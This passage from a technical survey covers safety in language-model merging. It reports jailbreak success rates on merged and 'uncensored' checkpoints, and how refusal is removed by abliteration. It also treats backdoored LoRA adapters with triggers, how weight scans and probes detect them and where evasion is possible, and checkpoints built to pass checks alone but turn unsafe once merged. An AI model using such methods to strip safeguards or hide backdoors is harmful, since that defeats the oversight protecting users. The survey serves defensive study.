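In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe. They tested with a fixed set of prompts and used an AI model called Llama Guard to classify the replies as safe or unsafe.

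SkillSafe-Bench, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, measures inheritance more systematically. Each of its 120 merged models adds one of two skills to an instruction-tuned base. One is mathematics, which the researchers trained as a LoRA adapter, and the other comes from "uncensored" versions of the bases, whose makers had removed the refusals. The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, on the fixed-prompt test of 400 requests for models merged by task arithmetic with coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0. The other three merging methods gave similar results, with at most 3.5 percentage points between the highest and the lowest.

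| Base and added skill | Unmerged base | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 19.5 | 17.5 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 17.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 48.3 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncensored | 19.5 | 26.8 | 32.5 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, uncensored | 17.0 | 18.2 | 24.7 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 53.0 |
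| Mistral-7B, uncensored | 48.3 | 50.7 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.7 | 65.2 |

A merge with a coefficient of 1 is the fine-tuned component itself, so the last column shows how unsafe each component was on its own. The uncensored version of Qwen scored 60.3 per cent, and the merges approach that figure as the coefficient grows. If the rate rose in a straight line, a coefficient of 0.6 would give 19.5 + 0.6 × (60.3 − 19.5) = 44 per cent, and the measured rate was 46 per cent. Llama's measured rate was 30.7 per cent, below the 38.6 per cent that a straight line would give.

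Three other public checkpoints, each an uncensored version of Qwen, fit the same pattern. On their own, two of them gave harmful replies to 63 and 68 per cent of the requests. When each was merged into Qwen with a coefficient of 0.6, the rates were 47 and 62 per cent. The third checkpoint's rate was 21 per cent, close to that of the unmodified Qwen, and merging it did not make Qwen measurably less safe. Tests of the separate checkpoints therefore predicted the safety of the merged models better than the label "uncensored" did.

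When the researchers added mathematics, the two strongly aligned bases, Qwen and Llama, did not become less safe on this test, but Mistral, which was weakly aligned to begin with, did. Ma and colleagues conclude that any merge reduces the refusals of a weakly aligned base. But the Mistral mathematics component scored 65.2 per cent by itself, about the same as the merges with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.8. The fine-tuning had therefore already made it less safe, and testing the component before merging would have shown this.

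Ordinary training can also slightly weaken the safety of a strongly aligned base model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, and merged the result back into Qwen with a coefficient of 0.6. The attack success rate rose from 20 to 28 per cent. With an adapter trained on code, the rate was 24 per cent.

### What the judges counted

The mathematics skill roughly halved the measured attack success rates of Qwen and Llama, but most of this drop came from how the replies were scored. Some of the requests, which came from HarmBench, were for copyrighted text. HarmBench's official check counts a reply to these as harmful only if it reproduces the text almost word for word, but Ma and colleagues had their two AI judges score these replies like the rest. When they later ran the official check on the copyright replies from their smaller set of 50 requests,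 it flagged none, whereas the judges had flagged 21 per cent. They therefore do not claim that learning mathematics makes a model safer.

The judges' general accuracy matters too. Their verdicts matched the researchers' own labels for 84 of 100 replies, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judges assigned their verdicts at random, with the same proportion of harmful ones. The reported κ of 0.66 implies that pₑ is about 0.53 and that the judges disagreed about a third as often as they would have by chance.

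HarmBench's own classifier did better alone, with a κ of 0.78. The other judge, Llama Guard, had a κ of only 0.42. It flagged far too many replies, and its attack success rates were 10 to 40 percentage points higher. Requiring both judges to agree keeps out those false alarms but misses some harmful replies.

The copyright error affected comparisons between models, because the mathematics merges gave fewer of the replies that the judges wrongly counted. Differences of a few points between merges in the table are therefore weak evidence, but the rise from 19.5 to 60.3 per cent is much too large for this kind of error to explain.

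A damaged model can also look safe because it can no longer answer anything usefully. Ma and colleagues checked for this with school-level mathematics problems. Qwen merged with the uncensored skill at a coefficient of 0.6 solved 80 per cent of them, the same share as the base model.

### Merges that pass one test and fail another

Ma and colleagues next used an automated search as an adaptive test on 50 of the 400 requests. The Qwen mathematics merge with a coefficient of 0.6 gave harmful replies to 10 per cent of these requests on the fixed-prompt test and 28 per cent under the search. Eight requests changed from safe to harmful replies and none changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this one-sided would happen about once in 128 trials. The rate for the corresponding Llama merge rose only from 6 to 12 per cent. A search five times as long raised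 the Qwen rate to 40 per cent but left the Llama rate at 12 per cent.

The copyright error made this gap look smaller than it was. Across all the Qwen mathematics merges that the researchers put through the search, the gap between the two tests averaged 17 percentage points, or 25 without the copyright requests. On Mistral, which already failed the fixed-prompt test, the search made almost no difference.

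Ma and colleagues had decided in advance to present a general gap between fixed-prompt and adaptive tests as their main finding only if it averaged more than 15 points. The gap was large for some base models and close to zero for others, so they instead reported that a good fixed-prompt score does not predict how a model will do under attack, and they disclosed the change.

A second attack, the template attack, put each request into several ready-made wordings. It was used to compare more bases, each with the mathematics skill added at a coefficient of 0.6. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

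| Base | Base, fixed prompts | Base, template attack | Merge, fixed prompts | Merge, template attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 76 | 10 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 | 54 | 14 | 70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 64 | 2 | 60 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

With other coefficients, the template attack succeeded 66 to 76 per cent of the time on the smaller Qwen model. Its success rate across the apparently safe Qwen and Gemma merges was 60 to 76 per cent, compared with only 22 to 24 per cent for Llama's mathematics merges. Gemma had the best fixed-prompt score of any base model in the study, yet the attack succeeded on most requests.

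Ma and colleagues had suspected that merging damages the deeper safety training that a fixed-prompt test barely measures. If so, the base models should have resisted the attack better than the merged models. The base versions of Gemma, Phi-4 and the smaller Qwen model resisted it no better, so Ma and colleagues think merged models often inherit the weakness from their bases.

The larger Qwen model is an exception. Its rate of harmful replies rose from 54 to 70 per cent after merging, or from 27 to 35 replies on 50 requests. With the automated search, the rate for the same pair fell from 20 to 10 per cent, so there is little reason to conclude that merging made this model either more or less safe.

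How safe a model looks also depends on the attack. Against Phi-4's mathematics merge, the template attack succeeded 14 per cent of the time and the automated search 32 per cent. Against Gemma's merge, the rates were 60 per cent for the templates and 4 per cent for the search. Ma and colleagues consider the search a poor way to rank model families, because a fixed amount of searching works better on some families than on others. They rank families by the template attack, so Phi-4's reputation for robustness is based mainly on one kind of test.

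The template attack isn't strictly an adaptive test, because its wordings do not change with the model. One wording alone succeeded 74 per cent of the time against the Qwen merge. Someone with no expertise in attacks could therefore have found this weakness by adding a few more wordings to the fixed list, which takes much less work than a search.

Testers need to search for attack prompts again on the merged model. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that attack prompts made for a particular model often stop working after small changes to its weights. A merged model could therefore resist every prompt that worked on its components and still be easy to break with new ones.

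### Flaws and safeguards that fade

When a merge dilutes a flaw, different parts of the flaw may fade at different speeds. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) studied models fine-tuned on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Such models give bad advice in the area they were trained on, and they also become misaligned more broadly, giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. (The paper calls the broad misalignment "emergent" because it appears during fine-tuning, not because a merge produced it.)

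Diluting these models reduced their broad misalignment at least as much as their narrow misalignment. After dilution, the Qwen2.5-14B model trained on bad medical advice kept 67 per cent of its narrow misalignment and 38 per cent of its broad misalignment. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 56 and 36 per cent. The difference was smaller for models trained on risky financial advice, and for Qwen the figures were 88 and 87 per cent.

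A tester who asked only general questions could therefore conclude that merging had mostly fixed the medical model, even though it still gave dangerous answers about medicine. Whoever merges the models can avoid this mistake by finding out which subjects each component was trained on and testing the merged model on those subjects.

Merging can dilute safeguards in the same way. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* tested merges of two Gemma-3-1B models, one for refusal and one for recognising harm, and found that refusal overwrote recognition. The refusal model refused 88 per cent of the attack prompts, and the merged models still refused 81 to 85 per cent. The recognition model assigned 77 per cent of medical prompts to the correct one of four harm levels, but no merged model exceeded 12.9 per cent, which is below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

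An auditor who measured only refusal would have approved all four merges. The merges also refused 19 to 27 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 7 per cent for the original Gemma model, so some of their apparent safety came from refusing too much.

The two task vectors were almost at right angles, which rules out a simple conflict of direction. The researchers attributed the loss to a difference in size, since the refusal vector was four to five times as large as the other in every layer. The refusal vector came from about 262,000 training examples and the other from 9,000. When the researchers retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples, the models produced by three of the four merging methods still classified no more than 10.5 per cent of prompts correctly. The model produced by the fourth reached 20 per cent but refused only 29 per cent of attacks. The difference in the amount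 of training data therefore does not fully explain the loss. The experiment covered only one small model and one pair of skills.

### Whether the base model sets a floor

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* gives a reason to worry less about a common kind of merge, between an instruction-tuned model and the pre-trained base it came from. Instruction tuning makes models overconfident, and adding back some of the base's weights partly corrects this, but those weights come from a model without full safety training. The paper describes the base as a "Safety Floor", arguing that anyone can already download it and that a merge of the two is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone".

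The researchers tested nine merges for each of two model families. ToxiGen tests for toxic text, and a higher score is safer. WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, so a lower score is safer. Some of the results follow.

| Instruction-tuned share | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
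| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

These figures do not quite support the word "inherently". All nine Qwen merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base on ToxiGen, and all nine Gemma merges scored above both their parents on WMDP. The differences are small and some may be noise. But the arithmetic of merging does not prevent a merged model from scoring below both its parents, so each merge needs to be tested separately.

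The paper's main result plausibly explains the higher WMDP scores. On several tests of knowledge and reasoning, the merged models were more accurate than either parent. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the best Gemma merge scored 44.3 per cent, compared with 42.4 for the base model and 39.8 for the instruction-tuned model. If merging makes a model better at recalling facts in general, it probably also makes the model better at recalling dangerous ones.

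The part of the argument about public availability is stronger. Someone who wants toxic text can already get it from the base model, so a merge that is about as toxic adds little to what that person can do. But most people who use a merge would otherwise have used the instruction-tuned model, so for them the merge should be compared with that model. When the base's share was only a tenth, Gemma lost about two thirds of the ToxiGen improvement from instruction tuning. The same merge followed instructions almost as well as the instruction-tuned model, scoring 76 per cent on a test where the base scored 19. Its users would have a capable assistant with much weaker safeguards and might not notice the change. The researchers warn that any such merge needs thorough safety testing before use.

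The floor argument does not apply well to merges of two fine-tuned models. In SkillSafe-Bench, the base is itself an aligned model, and adding the uncensored skill raised Qwen's attack success rate from 19.5 to as much as 61 per cent. The original pre-trained model has few refusals to lose, but it may not work as the floor either, because the harm a model can do also depends on its abilities, and fine-tuning adds abilities that the pre-trained model lacks. If two components each supplied part of a dangerous skill, the merged model could be more dangerous than the pre-trained model and either component. The availability argument would also fail, because nobody could have downloaded the complete skill before the merge.

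Peng and colleagues give some reason for optimism about merges that change an aligned model only slightly. They added random changes to the weights of four open models and found a "safety basin", a region around the aligned weights where the models stayed as safe as before. Outside it, safety dropped abruptly. When they blended Llama-2-7B with its chat version, safety also changed little near the chat version. A merge that stayed inside the basin would be as safe as the aligned model, which is much better than being only as safe as the base model.

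Gemma's sharp fall on ToxiGen does not fit this pattern. One possible reason is that Peng and colleagues used a different measure. They tested whether models refused 80 harmful requests, and they counted refusals by searching for certain phrases. The software sometimes counted a refusal when the Llama base model had repeated the safety instructions in its prompt. Another possible reason is that a task vector is not a random change. Peng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can take a model out of the basin, so a merge that adds the same changes might do so too.

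### Emergence by design and by accident

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* reports that researchers deliberately produced checkpoints that pass safety checks individually but form an unsafe model when merged, with harmful response rates of up to 85.4 per cent.

This shows that harm can emerge from combination in language models of ordinary size, although some of the components were less safe than the paper's summary suggests. The two altered Llama 2 checkpoints gave harmful replies to 26.3 and 29.0 per cent of requests, compared with 3.1 and 8.1 per cent for the originals. An auditor with the originals for comparison would have noticed the change, but might not have guessed that the merged model would reach 71.9 per cent. One altered Llama 3 checkpoint was much harder to spot, at 3.1 per cent compared with 1.9 per cent for the original.

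The same experiment included a control that bears on accidents. The researchers also merged the unaltered checkpoints, with these harmful response rates in per cent:

| Family | First component | Second component | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral | 25.0 | 21.9 | 24.0 |

Only the Llama 3 merge gave more harmful replies than both of its parents, with about 16 on 520 requests compared with about 5 and 10. According to the paper's introduction, ordinary merging can make models answer requests that either parent would reject, but these three pairs are poor evidence for that. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) likewise found average rates near zero on fixed prompts for ten pairwise merges of models from an aligned family, and traced their remaining weakness to the pre-trained model they share.

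Thirteen merges are far too few to show that accidental emergence is rare. Even if they were a random sample of all merges and none showed emergence, the true rate could be as high as 21 per cent, because a sample of 13 would miss a problem that common about one time in twenty (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05). They are not a random sample, because ten of them reuse the same five models, while people on public hubs combine a much wider variety of components, sometimes more than two at a time.

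SkillSafe-Bench includes 120 merges, but each adds only one task vector to a base, so none can show a harmful interaction between two task vectors. Zhu, Li and Cai found that interactions between task vectors do occur and can be large when one of the adapters comes from safety training, but they measured the first token of a reply, not whether the reply was harmful.

Comparing overall rates can also hide emergence. Suppose two components each give harmful replies to the same 10 requests out of 100, and the merged model gives harmful replies to 10 different ones. All three have an attack success rate of 10 per cent, yet every harmful reply from the merged model is new. The Mistral merge had a rate of 24 per cent, and its components had rates of 25 and 22 per cent. Those rates are consistent with many new harmful replies or none.

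To find out how often emergence happens by accident, researchers would need to sample merges broadly from public hubs, run the same tests on the base, every component and the merged model, and count the requests that only the merged model answered harmfully. They would need to repeat each test several times, since a model that samples its words at random may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. They would also need to test with attacks as well as fixed prompts, because otherwise a weakness like Gemma's, which the fixed prompts missed in the base, could look like something the merge had created.

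## Screening checkpoints before they are merged

An access-send-receive signature lets a defender judge a pair of apps without examining them together. If checkpoints had a comparable summary, a model hub could compute it once for each upload and warn people about dangerous merges before anyone made them. Researchers have published several screening methods, but most look for a flaw that a single checkpoint already has.

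### What a sufficient summary would need

Suppose the base model, the merging method and the coefficients are fixed. A summary of each checkpoint is sufficient if a defender can tell from the summaries alone whether the merged model is safe. The full weights are trivially sufficient, because the defender can use them to make the merge and test it. To be useful, summaries have to be much faster to check than merging and testing, because the checkpoints that share a popular base can form millions of pairs.

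A checkpoint's own test results are generally not enough to predict how a merge will behave. In the earlier example with the score xy, the task vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each score 0, but their sum scores 1. Two components that both have the task vector (1, 0) have the same individual scores as that pair, yet their sum, (2, 0), scores 0. Recording x and y would solve the problem, but they are all the weights this model has. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody knows which few numbers would be enough to record instead.

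Test results are also a poor guide to how well ordinary skills merge. *Model Merging* reports that models trained until they stopped improving merged no better than models trained for a single pass through the data. Its explanation is that longer training moves the task vector further from the direction that would improve all the tasks together.

A screen, like a virus scanner, can be useful without being sufficient. But a screen that flags only flaws already present in one component does not address harm that appears only when components are combined.

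### Twenty numbers from an adapter's weights

*PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced a classifier that checks adapters for backdoors using only their weights, and a collection of harmless and backdoored adapters for developing such tools. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduce each adapter to twenty numbers, based on its changes to four weight matrices in one layer of the model. These matrices control attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other words in the text.

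Each change is a sum of up to 16 simple patterns, and a singular value measures the strength of each pattern. With the singular values in descending order, σ₁ to σ₁₆, the detector calculates five statistics for each matrix:

- σ₁, the strength of the strongest pattern.
- The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and measures the overall size of the change.
- The strongest pattern's share of the total, E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆).
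- The entropy, H = −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ is the share of pattern j. It is low if a few patterns dominate.
- The kurtosis, which is high if a few entries are much larger than the rest.

The researchers expected a backdoor to show up in these numbers because it is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, and such a rule may need only a few strong patterns. With just three patterns, for example, strengths of 8, 1 and 1 (E = 0.8, H = 0.64) would look more like a backdoor than strengths of 4, 3 and 3 (E = 0.4, H = 1.09).

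Logistic regression then multiplies each of the twenty numbers by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The detector flags an adapter whose score exceeds a threshold.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a separate detector for each of three small base models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fitted each detector on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on another 50 of each. The harmless adapters came from public datasets for tasks such as following instructions, answering questions and writing code. Half of the backdoors responded to a rare string of characters and half to an ordinary-looking phrase. The detectors classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

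A detector that scores 100 per cent on a test with 50 harmless adapters could still make many mistakes on a hub. If it wrongly flagged 5.8 per cent of harmless adapters, it would have about a one in twenty chance of correctly clearing all 50 in the test. The same detector would wrongly flag about 5,800 of every 100,000 harmless adapters.

The test backdoors were also of the same two types the detector was trained on. The most informative statistic differed for each base model (kurtosis for Llama, E for Qwen and H for Gemma), so a defender needs new labelled adapters for every new base. The researchers assumed that the attacker does not try to evade the detector, and they call robustness to deliberate evasion an open problem.

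Every adapter the detector learned to flag had its own backdoor, and the experiments included no merges. The result is therefore evidence about inheritance, where a screen could keep a backdoored adapter out of a merge. It gives no evidence on whether the detector would flag adapters that are harmless until someone combines them.

### Scanning weights or probing behaviour

A defender can also run an adapter and look for odd behaviour. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, compared this approach with scanning the weights. The adapters in the study were meant to recognise prompt injections, text written to hijack an AI system. The backdoored ones classified injections as harmless whenever the trigger was present.

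The weight scan measures the size of an adapter's change to each of 196 matrices and calculates how much these sizes vary. The behavioural probe puts about twenty phrases, one at a time, in front of known injections and records how often the adapter lets the injections through. It then calculates the average rate across the phrases and the gap between the highest rate and that average. A large gap suggests that one phrase has a special effect on the adapter.

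On Qwen2.5-1.5B, both methods perfectly separated four clean adapters from 30 backdoored ones. Lelle then tried the methods on other base models. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Base model | Weight scan, AUC | Behavioural probe, correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 34 of 34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 7 of 7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.56 | 4 of 4 |

The probe used the thresholds set on the smallest Qwen model unchanged. The weight scan failed on the larger Qwen model because the random starting point of training affected the measurements more than the backdoor did. Lelle tried 19 weight statistics on that model, and the best caught only nine of 19 backdoored adapters without flagging a clean one. On Llama, a different statistic, the average size of the weight changes, separated backdoored from clean adapters in all six cases tested. The scan's threshold also depended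 on an adapter's rank, which is the number of patterns it can contain. On the smallest Qwen model, a threshold set for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32.

Lelle also found that most measures of how concentrated a change was did little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64. Lelle tested each statistic separately and over the whole adapter, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues combined several from one layer, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the idea behind their twenty-number detector. The strongest signs of a backdoor in Lelle's adapters were also outside the attention matrices, in a part of the model that the twenty numbers do not cover. Both groups of researchers agree that a weight detector must be recalibrated for each base model.

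The probe's weakness is that the defender has to guess a phrase close to the trigger. When Lelle removed every phrase that resembled the trigger, the probe found 25 or 26 of the 30 backdoored adapters, depending on the statistic. With another trigger, made of common words, the gap statistic failed completely unless a phrase resembled the trigger. The thresholds are also based on only four clean adapters, and the evidence that the thresholds transfer comes from 11 adapters on two other base models.

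Lelle points out that a weight scan requires separating an adapter's update from the base model's weights, which is a good reason to scan before merging. But both methods were tested on one adapter at a time, and every backdoor they found was already in that adapter.

### Overlap with the directions that control refusal

A component can make a merge less safe without containing a backdoor, because it may simply have lost its refusals. Ma and colleagues designed a screen for this. It starts from a public "abliterated" version of the base model, whose makers edited the weights to remove refusal. Subtracting the abliterated model from the base shows what the edit took away. In each layer, the strongest few patterns in this difference define the safety subspace, S. The screen then measures how much of another component's task vector τ lies in S:

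overlap = |Pτ|² / |τ|²

where Pτ is the part of τ inside S. An overlap of 1 means that the whole task vector is in S, and 0 means that none of it is.

Suppose S is a line in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the task vector is (5, 0). The part of the vector along the line has length 5 × 0.6 = 3, so it is (1.8, 2.4). The overlap is 9/25 = 0.36. The rest of the vector, (3.2, −2.4), is at right angles to the line.

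The calculation doesn't require harmful prompts or running a model. It is useful only if S is related to safety, so Ma and colleagues tested this in a control experiment by removing the strongest direction in S from Qwen2.5-7B itself. The attack success rate on the fixed-prompt test rose from 20 to 64 per cent, while accuracy fell only from 80 to 79 per cent on school-level mathematics and from 74 to 73 per cent on a test of general knowledge. That direction therefore matters far more for refusal than for the abilities tested.

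Task vectors for mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law all had an overlap of about 0.001, which is no more than chance would produce. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, the width of Qwen's layers, a random vector has on average 8/3,584, or about 0.002, of its squared length in an eight-dimensional subspace. The uncensored component that Ma and colleagues used in their main experiments had an overlap of 0.99. They acknowledge that this is partly by construction, because its makers had removed refusal with the same method used for the model that defined S.

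The code adapter was a fairer test because it was not used to define S. Its low overlap suggested that merging it would do little harm to refusal, and the merged model's attack success rates stayed close to the base model's. On the adaptive test, the rate was 50 per cent for the merged model and 48 per cent for the base model.

### Uncensored models that the overlap misses

Ma and colleagues then measured attack success rates for six public versions of Qwen2.5-7B whose makers described them as uncensored or abliterated. They tested each checkpoint before any merging.

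| Checkpoint | Overlap with S | Attack success rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Same method as the model that defined S | 0.99 | 61 |
| Developer A, version 2 | 0.32 | 68 |
| Developer B, version 1.0 | 0.29 | 67 |
| Developer A, version 1 | 0.003 | 21 |
| Developer B, version 1.1 | 0.002 | 42 |
| Developer C, trained on examples | 0.001 | 63 |

Five of the six checkpoints had lost much of their tendency to refuse, but only one had a high overlap. Developer C's checkpoint was among the most harmful, yet the screen could not distinguish it from a mathematics adapter. No overlap threshold classifies all six correctly, because the one checkpoint that was about as safe as ordinary Qwen had a higher overlap than two of the harmful ones.

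A task vector from ordinary training can also weaken safety while lying mostly outside S. Merging in the task vector from training on the Alpaca instructions made Qwen somewhat less safe, although its overlap with S was only 0.034.

Ma and colleagues also tried to use the overlap and other features of the weights to predict how much a merge would raise the success rate of an adaptive test. Their predictions for a base model left out of the fitting were no better than chance, although they had very little data, from only three bases and two skills. They conclude that the overlap detects one method of removing refusal rather than loss of refusal in general. They say that testing the component directly is more sensitive, but that the screen has the advantages of needing no data and suggesting a repair.

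### Removing the overlap with SubSafe-Merge

The repair, SubSafe-Merge, removes the part of each task vector that lies in S before adding the vector to the base. In the example with two weights, it would add (3.2, −2.4) instead of (5, 0). Ma and colleagues tested it on merges with the uncensored component at a coefficient of 0.6. The figures are attack success rates in per cent, with fixed-prompt results first and adaptive second.

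| Base model | Unmerged base | Ordinary merge | SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 / 48 | 46 / 54 | 18 / 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 / 22 | 31 / 34 | 18 / 16 |
| Mistral-7B | 48 / 50 | 59 / 68 | 48 / 66 |

On the fixed-prompt test, SubSafe-Merge brought all three models back to about the level of the base, and their mathematics scores stayed within two percentage points of the ordinary merge. Using a smaller coefficient was less effective, as an ordinary Qwen merge at 0.2 still had a rate of 27 per cent.

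The results of the adaptive test are less convincing. On Qwen and Llama, the repaired merges did better than the base models, but each result comes from only 50 requests. On Mistral, SubSafe-Merge hardly helped. Under the template attack, the repaired Qwen merge gave harmful replies to 76 per cent of requests, the same as the base. SubSafe-Merge can remove damage that a component introduces, but there is no good evidence that it makes a model more robust than its base.

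It also repairs only what the screen can detect. For the checkpoint with an overlap of 0.32, it lowered the fixed-prompt rate of the merge from 62 to 42 per cent, still twice the base model's rate. For Developer C's checkpoint, the rate fell only from 47 to 45 per cent.

Each of these merges added one task vector to an aligned base, and the damage came from that vector. Ma and colleagues did not test the screen or the repair on a flaw that appears only when two task vectors are combined. Like the weight signature results, their results concern inherited flaws.

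### How much of safety lies in a subspace

The control experiment suggests that refusal depends heavily on a few directions in the weights. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) tested the broader claim that safety as a whole has its own subspace and found no evidence for it in five Llama and Qwen models.

One group of researchers built candidate subspaces from the weight changes that alignment or safety training produced. They then fine-tuned the models further, on either mathematics or harmful examples, and measured how much of each new weight change fell inside the subspace, using the same ratio as the overlap screen. The harmful changes overlapped no more than the useful ones. Both overlaps grew in proportion to the size of the subspace, as they would for a random vector.

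In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were harmful and the rest were mathematics problems. When Ponkshe and colleagues removed the part of the resulting change that lay in the subspace, the model became less harmful but also worse at mathematics. This targeted the harm no better than removing random directions did.

The two studies can be reconciled. Alignment training teaches a model many things besides refusal, such as how to follow instructions, so a subspace built from it also contains general abilities. Abliteration is a much narrower edit. It is plausible both that Ma and colleagues found directions important for refusal and that fine-tuning can make a model harmful without using them. Developer C's checkpoint is an example of such fine-tuning.

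A defender can catch more kinds of refusal removal by also looking at how the model processes prompts. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, combines two signals, both of which compare a checkpoint with a trusted copy of its base:

- The activation gap measures how differently the model responds internally to harmful and harmless prompts, along the directions linked to refusal. The audit divides the checkpoint's gap by the base model's, so the result is near 1 if refusal is intact and falls towards 0 as it disappears.
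- The weight signal is the strongest pattern's share of the change in the weights, calculated from squared singular values. It catches some edits that remove refusal along several directions at once, which the activation gap can miss, but it also reacts to narrow edits that have nothing to do with refusal.

On 57 uncensored checkpoints and 37 harmless ones, the AUC was 0.84 for the activation gap, 0.90 for the weight signal and 0.95 for the two together. When Hurtado set the threshold without using the model family under test, the combined audit caught 90 per cent of the uncensored checkpoints and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the harmless ones.

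These results are much better than the overlap screen's, although the two studies used different checkpoints. The audit needs an authentic copy of the base model, and Hurtado found that a determined uploader could defeat it, so a pass does not prove that a checkpoint is safe. The harmless group included some merged models, but the study did not examine merges that had lost their refusals even though their components had kept them. The audit detects missing refusal in an existing checkpoint, but does not predict what will happen when that checkpoint is merged with another.

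### Comparing components with one another

A screen that compares components at least examines them together rather than one at a time. Harter and Rowe's clustering did this for malware, treating unusual similarity as a sign of common origin. But checkpoints that people can merge normally all descend from one base, so they resemble each other whether or not they are dangerous together.

In the worked example with four weights, the two components resemble each other mostly because they share a base, so the resemblance means little. Their weights, (16, 11, 6, 10) and (12, 11, 18, 9), have a cosine similarity of 0.87, but their task vectors, (6, 1, −4, 0) and (2, 1, 8, −1), have a similarity of −0.31. The resemblance is far stronger in real models, because ordinary fine-tuning changes each weight very little.

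For merging, the lack of a common origin is the more useful warning. The audit in *Audit Before You Merge* accepts an adapter only if its declared base is exactly the model under test and the total size of its change exceeds a small minimum. Only 7.5 per cent of 80 randomly chosen public adapters passed, and 66 per cent of those that would load had the wrong base. One adapter made for Llama 3 seriously damaged a merge on Llama 3.1. A simple merge that included it lost 21.7 percentage points on a mathematics test, but lost only 9.2 points after the audit excluded that adapter and another that did almost nothing. *Audit Before You Merge* describes these checks as necessary but not sufficient and treats backdoors as a separate problem.

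By subtracting the base, a defender can compare what each component has learned. Zhu, Li and Cai found that the most obvious measure, the angle between two task vectors, did not predict which adapters would interact. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried 28 measures together. Some compare the task vectors, and others compare how the two models respond to a few sample images or how their errors would change if the weights or the images changed slightly.

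The researchers fine-tuned an image model for each of 20 tasks and merged each of the 190 possible pairs by five methods. They then fitted a weighted sum of the measures to predict how much of the separate models' accuracy each merge would keep. To test it, they left out every pair involving one task, fitted the sum on the remaining pairs, and repeated this for each task. They did all of this for two versions of the image model.

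The correlation between predicted and actual results on the omitted pairs ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the method and the model, so the predictions accounted for roughly a fifth to a half of the variation. The most consistent warning sign was a large difference between the two models' gradients, which measure how each model's errors would change with small changes to its weights. Some other measures counted in favour of a merge under one method and against it under another.

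A hub could compute few of the 28 measures from a short stored summary of each checkpoint. The angle between two task vectors, for example, requires both complete vectors. A model's average response to a fixed set of images is much shorter, and a hub could compute it once. But leaving out the measures based on such responses made almost no difference to the predictions for one of the two image models, and lowered the average correlation for the other by only about 0.06.

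This approach could in principle detect a flaw that exists only in the combination, because its prediction depends on both components and on the merging method. But Zhou and colleagues tested only whether it predicts the accuracy of image classifiers. The uncensored Qwen merges kept nearly all their accuracy on mathematics while losing their refusals, so results about accuracy do not show that the same measures would predict safety.

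Rahamim and colleagues had proposed that some models merge well whatever their partner, and had measured this by merging each model with random partners. Zhou and colleagues found that success also depends on the partner and the method, which counts against giving each checkpoint a single score. For safety, even an accurate average over partners would be misleading, because a checkpoint that is safe with 999 partners and dangerous with one would get an excellent score.

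## Testing and repairing the merged model

Anyone who has chosen the checkpoints can merge them and test the result instead of predicting how they will combine. The whole file is available before release, so a tester can also inspect its internal values and compare it with the base and the components. A harmful reply counts as a failure whether a component already had the flaw or the merge created it.

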